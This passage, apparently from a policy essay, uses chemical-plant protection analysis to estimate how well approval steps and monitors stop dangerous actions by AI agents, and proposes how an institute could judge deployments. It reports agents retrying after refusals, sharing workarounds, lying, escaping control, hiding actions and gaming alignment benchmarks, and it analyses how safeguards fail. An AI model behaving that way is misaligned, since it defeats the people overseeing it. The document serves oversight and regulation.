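Chemical engineers have faced a similar problem for decades, because many plants rely on an operator to respond when an alarm sounds. They often estimate the benefit of safeguards using layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which multiplies the frequency of a dangerous event by the probability that each safeguard fails. If a tank would overflow once in ten years without safeguards, the operator fails to respond one time in ten, and an automatic valve fails one time in 100, it will overflow about once in 10,000 years.

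Engineers commonly credit an operator with reducing risk by up to a factor of ten. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator (HSE), classes alarms as "low integrity" if the claimed reduction is tenfold or less. A company can claim more, but the alarm and the operator's response then count as a safety instrumented system, which has to meet a stricter standard. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) found that some companies gave alarms no credit, while others allowed up to a hundredfold reduction.

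*Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)*, published by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, considers it inappropriate to assume even a tenfold reduction when operators face nuisance alarms or floods of alarms and have no response procedures. If nobody has shown that the alarm system performs acceptably, it recommends assuming that the response fails at least half the time. If the response failed half the time, the tank would overflow once in 2,000 years instead of once in 10,000.

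An AI developer has no reason to expect better treatment. Most permission prompts are nuisance alarms, because the requested action is harmless. An institute could adopt the 50% failure rate as a starting point for untested approval steps, but Anthropic's testers failed more often than that, which is another reason to give an approval step no credit until the developer has tested it.

The suggested pass mark for the most serious actions is a miss rate under 1%. This amounts to claiming a hundredfold reduction in risk, the top of the range in chemical plants, and achieving it would take very high coverage. With 90% coverage and a 1% miss rate, 10.9% of dangerous actions still get through, which is only a ninefold reduction. Even with a miss rate of 0.5%, a hundredfold reduction requires coverage of about 99.5%.

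Chemical engineers also disagree about how far to trust these calculations. *LOPA*, a paper from an Institution of Chemical Engineers symposium, warns that the method looks simple and can lead people to conclude wrongly that they have shown enough risk reduction. Chemical plants are also an easier case than AI, because an AI model may learn how its safeguards work.

### Why the sums may fail for AI

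The formulas treat dangerous actions as random events, but an agent that is refused can try another way. If each attempt has a 14.5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts does is 79%. Even an agent that isn't malicious may keep trying in order to finish its task. If agents share what they learn, as OpenAI's did, later attempts may be more likely to succeed.

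The protocol's protection therefore depends heavily on how people respond to the first refusal. If every refusal of a seriously dangerous action pauses the agent until someone has investigated, the agent gets only one chance and the figure stays at 14.5%. If reviewers just click "no" and the agent carries on, a protocol with the same coverage and miss rate gives much less protection.

The actions that get through may also be more harmful than average. Suppose agents attempt 90 actions that would each do $10,000 of damage and ten that would each do $1 million. A protocol that stops all 90 of the smaller ones and half of the larger ones stops 95% of dangerous actions but prevents only 54% of the damage. An institute should ask for separate estimates for the most harmful actions, even though each will rest on fewer tests.

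Capability also changes between models. A developer measures coverage and miss rates with one model, but its successor may find routes that nobody knew about or write more convincing requests. If the miss rate rises from 5% to 20%, the share that gets through at 90% coverage almost doubles, to 28%. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale", in which case old test results would give little warning.

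The largest uncertainty is usually how often agents will attempt something dangerous. Without that number, a tenfold reduction in risk means little. A protocol that achieves it would lower a one in ten yearly chance of catastrophe to one in 100, and a one in 100,000 chance to one in a million. Developers in these two situations could both truthfully report a tenfold reduction, although the first deployment would be 10,000 times as dangerous as the second.

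Nobody has a reliable way to estimate this base rate for catastrophic attempts. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Developers report results on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra notes that training may have taught the models to game them. She finds it hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

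### Counting incidents

Reports of real incidents are another possible source of base rates. The Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK's AI Security Institute funds, counted more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June (OECD, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, 2026). They included cases in which AI systems escaped their users' control, lied, ignored instructions or acted harmfully.

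This is good evidence that such behaviour happens outside laboratories, but not that AI became twice as dangerous in a month. If agents carried out a billion tasks in June and two billion in July, the rate of incidents per task hardly changed. News coverage may also have led people to report more incidents, since Hugging Face announced its breach in mid-July. Most of the 300 would probably not count as loss of control under a narrow definition, because a chatbot that lies to its user is still easy to switch off.

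Counts can also be too low, because an incident is counted only if someone notices it and chooses to report it. Developers see many incidents that nobody else can. AISI took about three days to notice that its test agents were acting against real people. An agent that successfully hid its actions would not appear in the figures.

Incident reports are more useful for disproving a claim than for estimating a rate. If a developer says its agents would break out of a test environment less than once in 100 years and they do so in the first year, the estimate was probably wrong. The absence of a catastrophe is much weaker evidence. By the same rule that testers use for clean runs, three years without a catastrophe rule out only average rates above about one a year, at 95% confidence. To estimate a rate from these reports, an institute would need developers to disclose how many actions their agents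 take, and the definition of an incident would have to stay the same from month to month.

### Whether human control can keep up

Nobody can measure the overall risk, so the disagreement about human control depends largely on what people expect of future systems. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, take the more optimistic view. They see the summer's incidents as primarily a security problem and argue that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. But they still consider control unsolved, and they want more research, practical tools based on existing methods, and changes inside companies so that staff use those tools. They also want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do.

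Kapoor and Narayanan think developers would achieve more by spending extra money on control than on alignment, which tries to give models the right aims. Control works whatever aims a model has. They also want separate defences against particular dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. These defences could limit the harm from actions that get past every safeguard.

Their best argument is that the agents' misbehaviour became public, and drew a fierce reaction, while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. If future dangers also arrive gradually, people will have chances to correct their mistakes, and control may improve as fast as the models do.

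But the incidents that people noticed are a biased sample, because successfully concealed ones are missing from it. Warnings also help only if someone acts on them, and OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble in May and June without ending the tests. Kapoor and Narayanan concede part of this, writing that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to the risks of developing and testing models, and underestimated how quickly cyber capabilities could improve. Their optimism about control now depends on the same companies investing enough in it.

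Pessimists mostly agree that the risk from today's models is low. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, holds this view, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'*, but he puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. He is concerned about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, which might emerge as AI systems build their own successors. He writes that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He made the same distinction between present and future systems ten months earlier in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he posted as evhub (2025).

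The strength of this position is that success with today's agents may not carry over to future systems. A reviewer can refuse a dangerous database change because people understand databases. If nobody can understand a system's plans, more reviewers and more time may not help, and all the safeguards that depend on human judgement could fail for the same reason. In the earlier sums, the miss rate would then rise towards 100% and the failures would no longer be independent.

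Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement that nobody can check against past cases, and the United Nations' scientific panel gave no probability. People can still refuse the training runs and changes to permissions that might lead to superintelligence, so human control may be most valuable before such a system exists.

That reply assumes the people with authority would refuse. City AM reports that Samuel Marks, who leads scalable oversight work at Anthropic, attributed continued development to commercial incentives and a belief that less careful rivals would otherwise get ahead. Someone who thinks refusing only hands the lead to a worse company may approve a step they consider dangerous. This is a good reason to give an outside body the power to refuse as well.

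AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* concludes that current oversight methods largely work but depend on conditions that are likely to stop holding before newer methods are ready. The 25 experts interviewed for it disagreed about whether monitoring and blocking agents' actions will be enough to prevent harm.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that control will fail without more investment, and Hubinger accepts that present risk is low. An institute can regulate a particular agent without deciding who is right about superintelligence, but it needs to know why that agent is safe now, because some reasons will hold for longer than others.

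### Why present risk may be low

Anthropic's risk reports are the most detailed public attempt by a developer to answer that question. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) judged the risk that Anthropic's deployed models' own misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

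In its August argument, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the problems it knows about should do little harm, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. It considers its safeguards "likely" to prevent a catastrophe from known problems or from misalignment that appears only in certain situations. It considers them only "somewhat likely" to do so in the worst case, where misalignment is both pervasive and unknown.

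In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but more because the models' capabilities were limited than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

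Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A longer investigation with access to staff and systems might have found stronger or weaker safeguards than the report describes.

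If they are right, the reassurance has a short life. A simple model shows why:

yearly risk = chance the model is capable × chance it tries, if capable × share that gets through.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance that a model could cause a catastrophe, a 10% chance that it would try if it could, and a 14.5% chance that the attempt would get past the safeguards. The yearly risk is then about one in 7,000. If the first figure is 50% for a new model and the others stay the same, the risk rises to about one in 140. To bring the risk back down, the safeguards would have to let through only 0.3% of attempts. More generally, safeguards that looked adequate because the model was weak may never have been seriously tested.

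This margin appears to be shrinking. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more private data than the October review, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

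Kapoor and Narayanan could reasonably reply that the best time to improve control is while models have limited capabilities. That is true if developers use the time, and if they have another argument for safety before models become too capable for the argument from weakness to hold.

### Accepting, limiting or refusing a deployment

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulations require them for offshore oil and gas installations. Anthropic's risk reports resemble safety cases but cover its models in general, whereas an institute needs a case for each important deployment. The case should name the model, the number of agents, what they can access and how long the approval would last.

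An institute can learn from METR's May review of an earlier Anthropic report (METR, 2026). Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed if the report had been its only evidence, but it was persuaded by other information, including its own tests of the model.

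For an institute in that position, a temporary approval with a deadline for the missing evidence seems fairer than refusal or full approval. The deployment is probably safe, but full approval would give the developer little reason to provide better evidence next time, when the conclusion that the deployment is safe might be wrong.

The institute also needs rules for how much credit each safeguard gets. It should use the upper bound on a miss rate rather than the best estimate, and count actions as uncovered unless the developer shows that they are covered. It could assume that at least a tenth of failures are shared until an analysis supports a lower figure.

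Without a reliable base rate, the institute can work backwards from the harm it is prepared to tolerate:

highest tolerable number of attempts = tolerable number of successes ÷ share that gets through.

Suppose the limit is one wrongful deletion of a live database in ten years. If 14.5% of attempts get through, the agents can make no more than about 0.7 attempts a year, or one every 17 months. The developer can compare this rate with its logs. If the logs show one attempt a month, that is about 17 times the limit, and the case fails under any plausible adjustment to the figures.

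Approval steps and monitors can add protection, but they can't on their own justify a deployment that could cause a catastrophe. Suppose the institute would tolerate a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe each year, and that an excellent protocol lets through only 1.5% of attempts. By the same calculation, agents could then make no more than one attempt in 15,000 years. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence would take about 45,000 years of operation without an attempt. The case for deployment therefore has to rest on something else, such as strong evidence that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe or has no access to what it would need.

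For the agent that maintains a developer's cluster, the decisions might look like this:

| Proposed use | What the evidence supports | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Editing code on its own branch | Staff can undo the damage even if every safeguard fails | Accept |
| Merging code into shared software | Reviewers have passed their tests, but nobody has measured coverage | Accept for six months with a cap on the number of agents, and require an audit of coverage |
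| Changing live databases | Logs show one dangerous attempt a month | Refuse direct access, but let the agent draft changes for an engineer to run |
| Training its successor with access to the weights | The case depends on the model being unable to deceive its monitors, and recent tests leave this in doubt | Refuse until the developer removes the access or supplies better evidence |

A condition is useful only if someone can check it. An inspector can check a limit of 100 agents or a ban on internet access, but not an instruction to "maintain appropriate oversight". Conditions should also reduce the harm done if the argument is wrong. Cutting an agent's permissions does this, but another layer of review may not.

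An institute that uses pessimistic figures can still approve models whose possible harm is small or easy to reverse, because the loss is tolerable even on those figures. The objection that it will refuse almost everything is stronger for a model with large benefits, such as one that hospitals want. For such a model, the institute should also estimate the harm of waiting, and tell the developer which claim failed so that the developer knows what to fix. It may still refuse when the possible harm is irreversible and nobody can test the developer's main claim.

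A developer might not stop on its own when its safety case fails. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Nathan Calvin of Encode criticised the third version of Anthropic's safety policy for abandoning the company's commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk, whatever its rivals did. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. A developer may have good reasons to want that flexibility, but an institute then can't count on it to stop. An institute without the legal power to stop a developer can at least publish its finding and the reasons for it.

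Publication also helps with the difficulty Cotra identifies, because nobody can develop common standards from private judgements. The institute should publish as much of each case as security allows, along with the strongest objection its own staff could find. Staff who worked with the developer on the case should not write that objection.

An accepted case should lapse when the facts behind it change. A new model, wider permissions, many more agents, or a test result showing an ability the developer had assumed the model lacked would each require a new decision. If an incident occurs that the developer had described in the case as very unlikely, the agents should lose the relevant permission the same day and get it back only after the developer has revised the argument.
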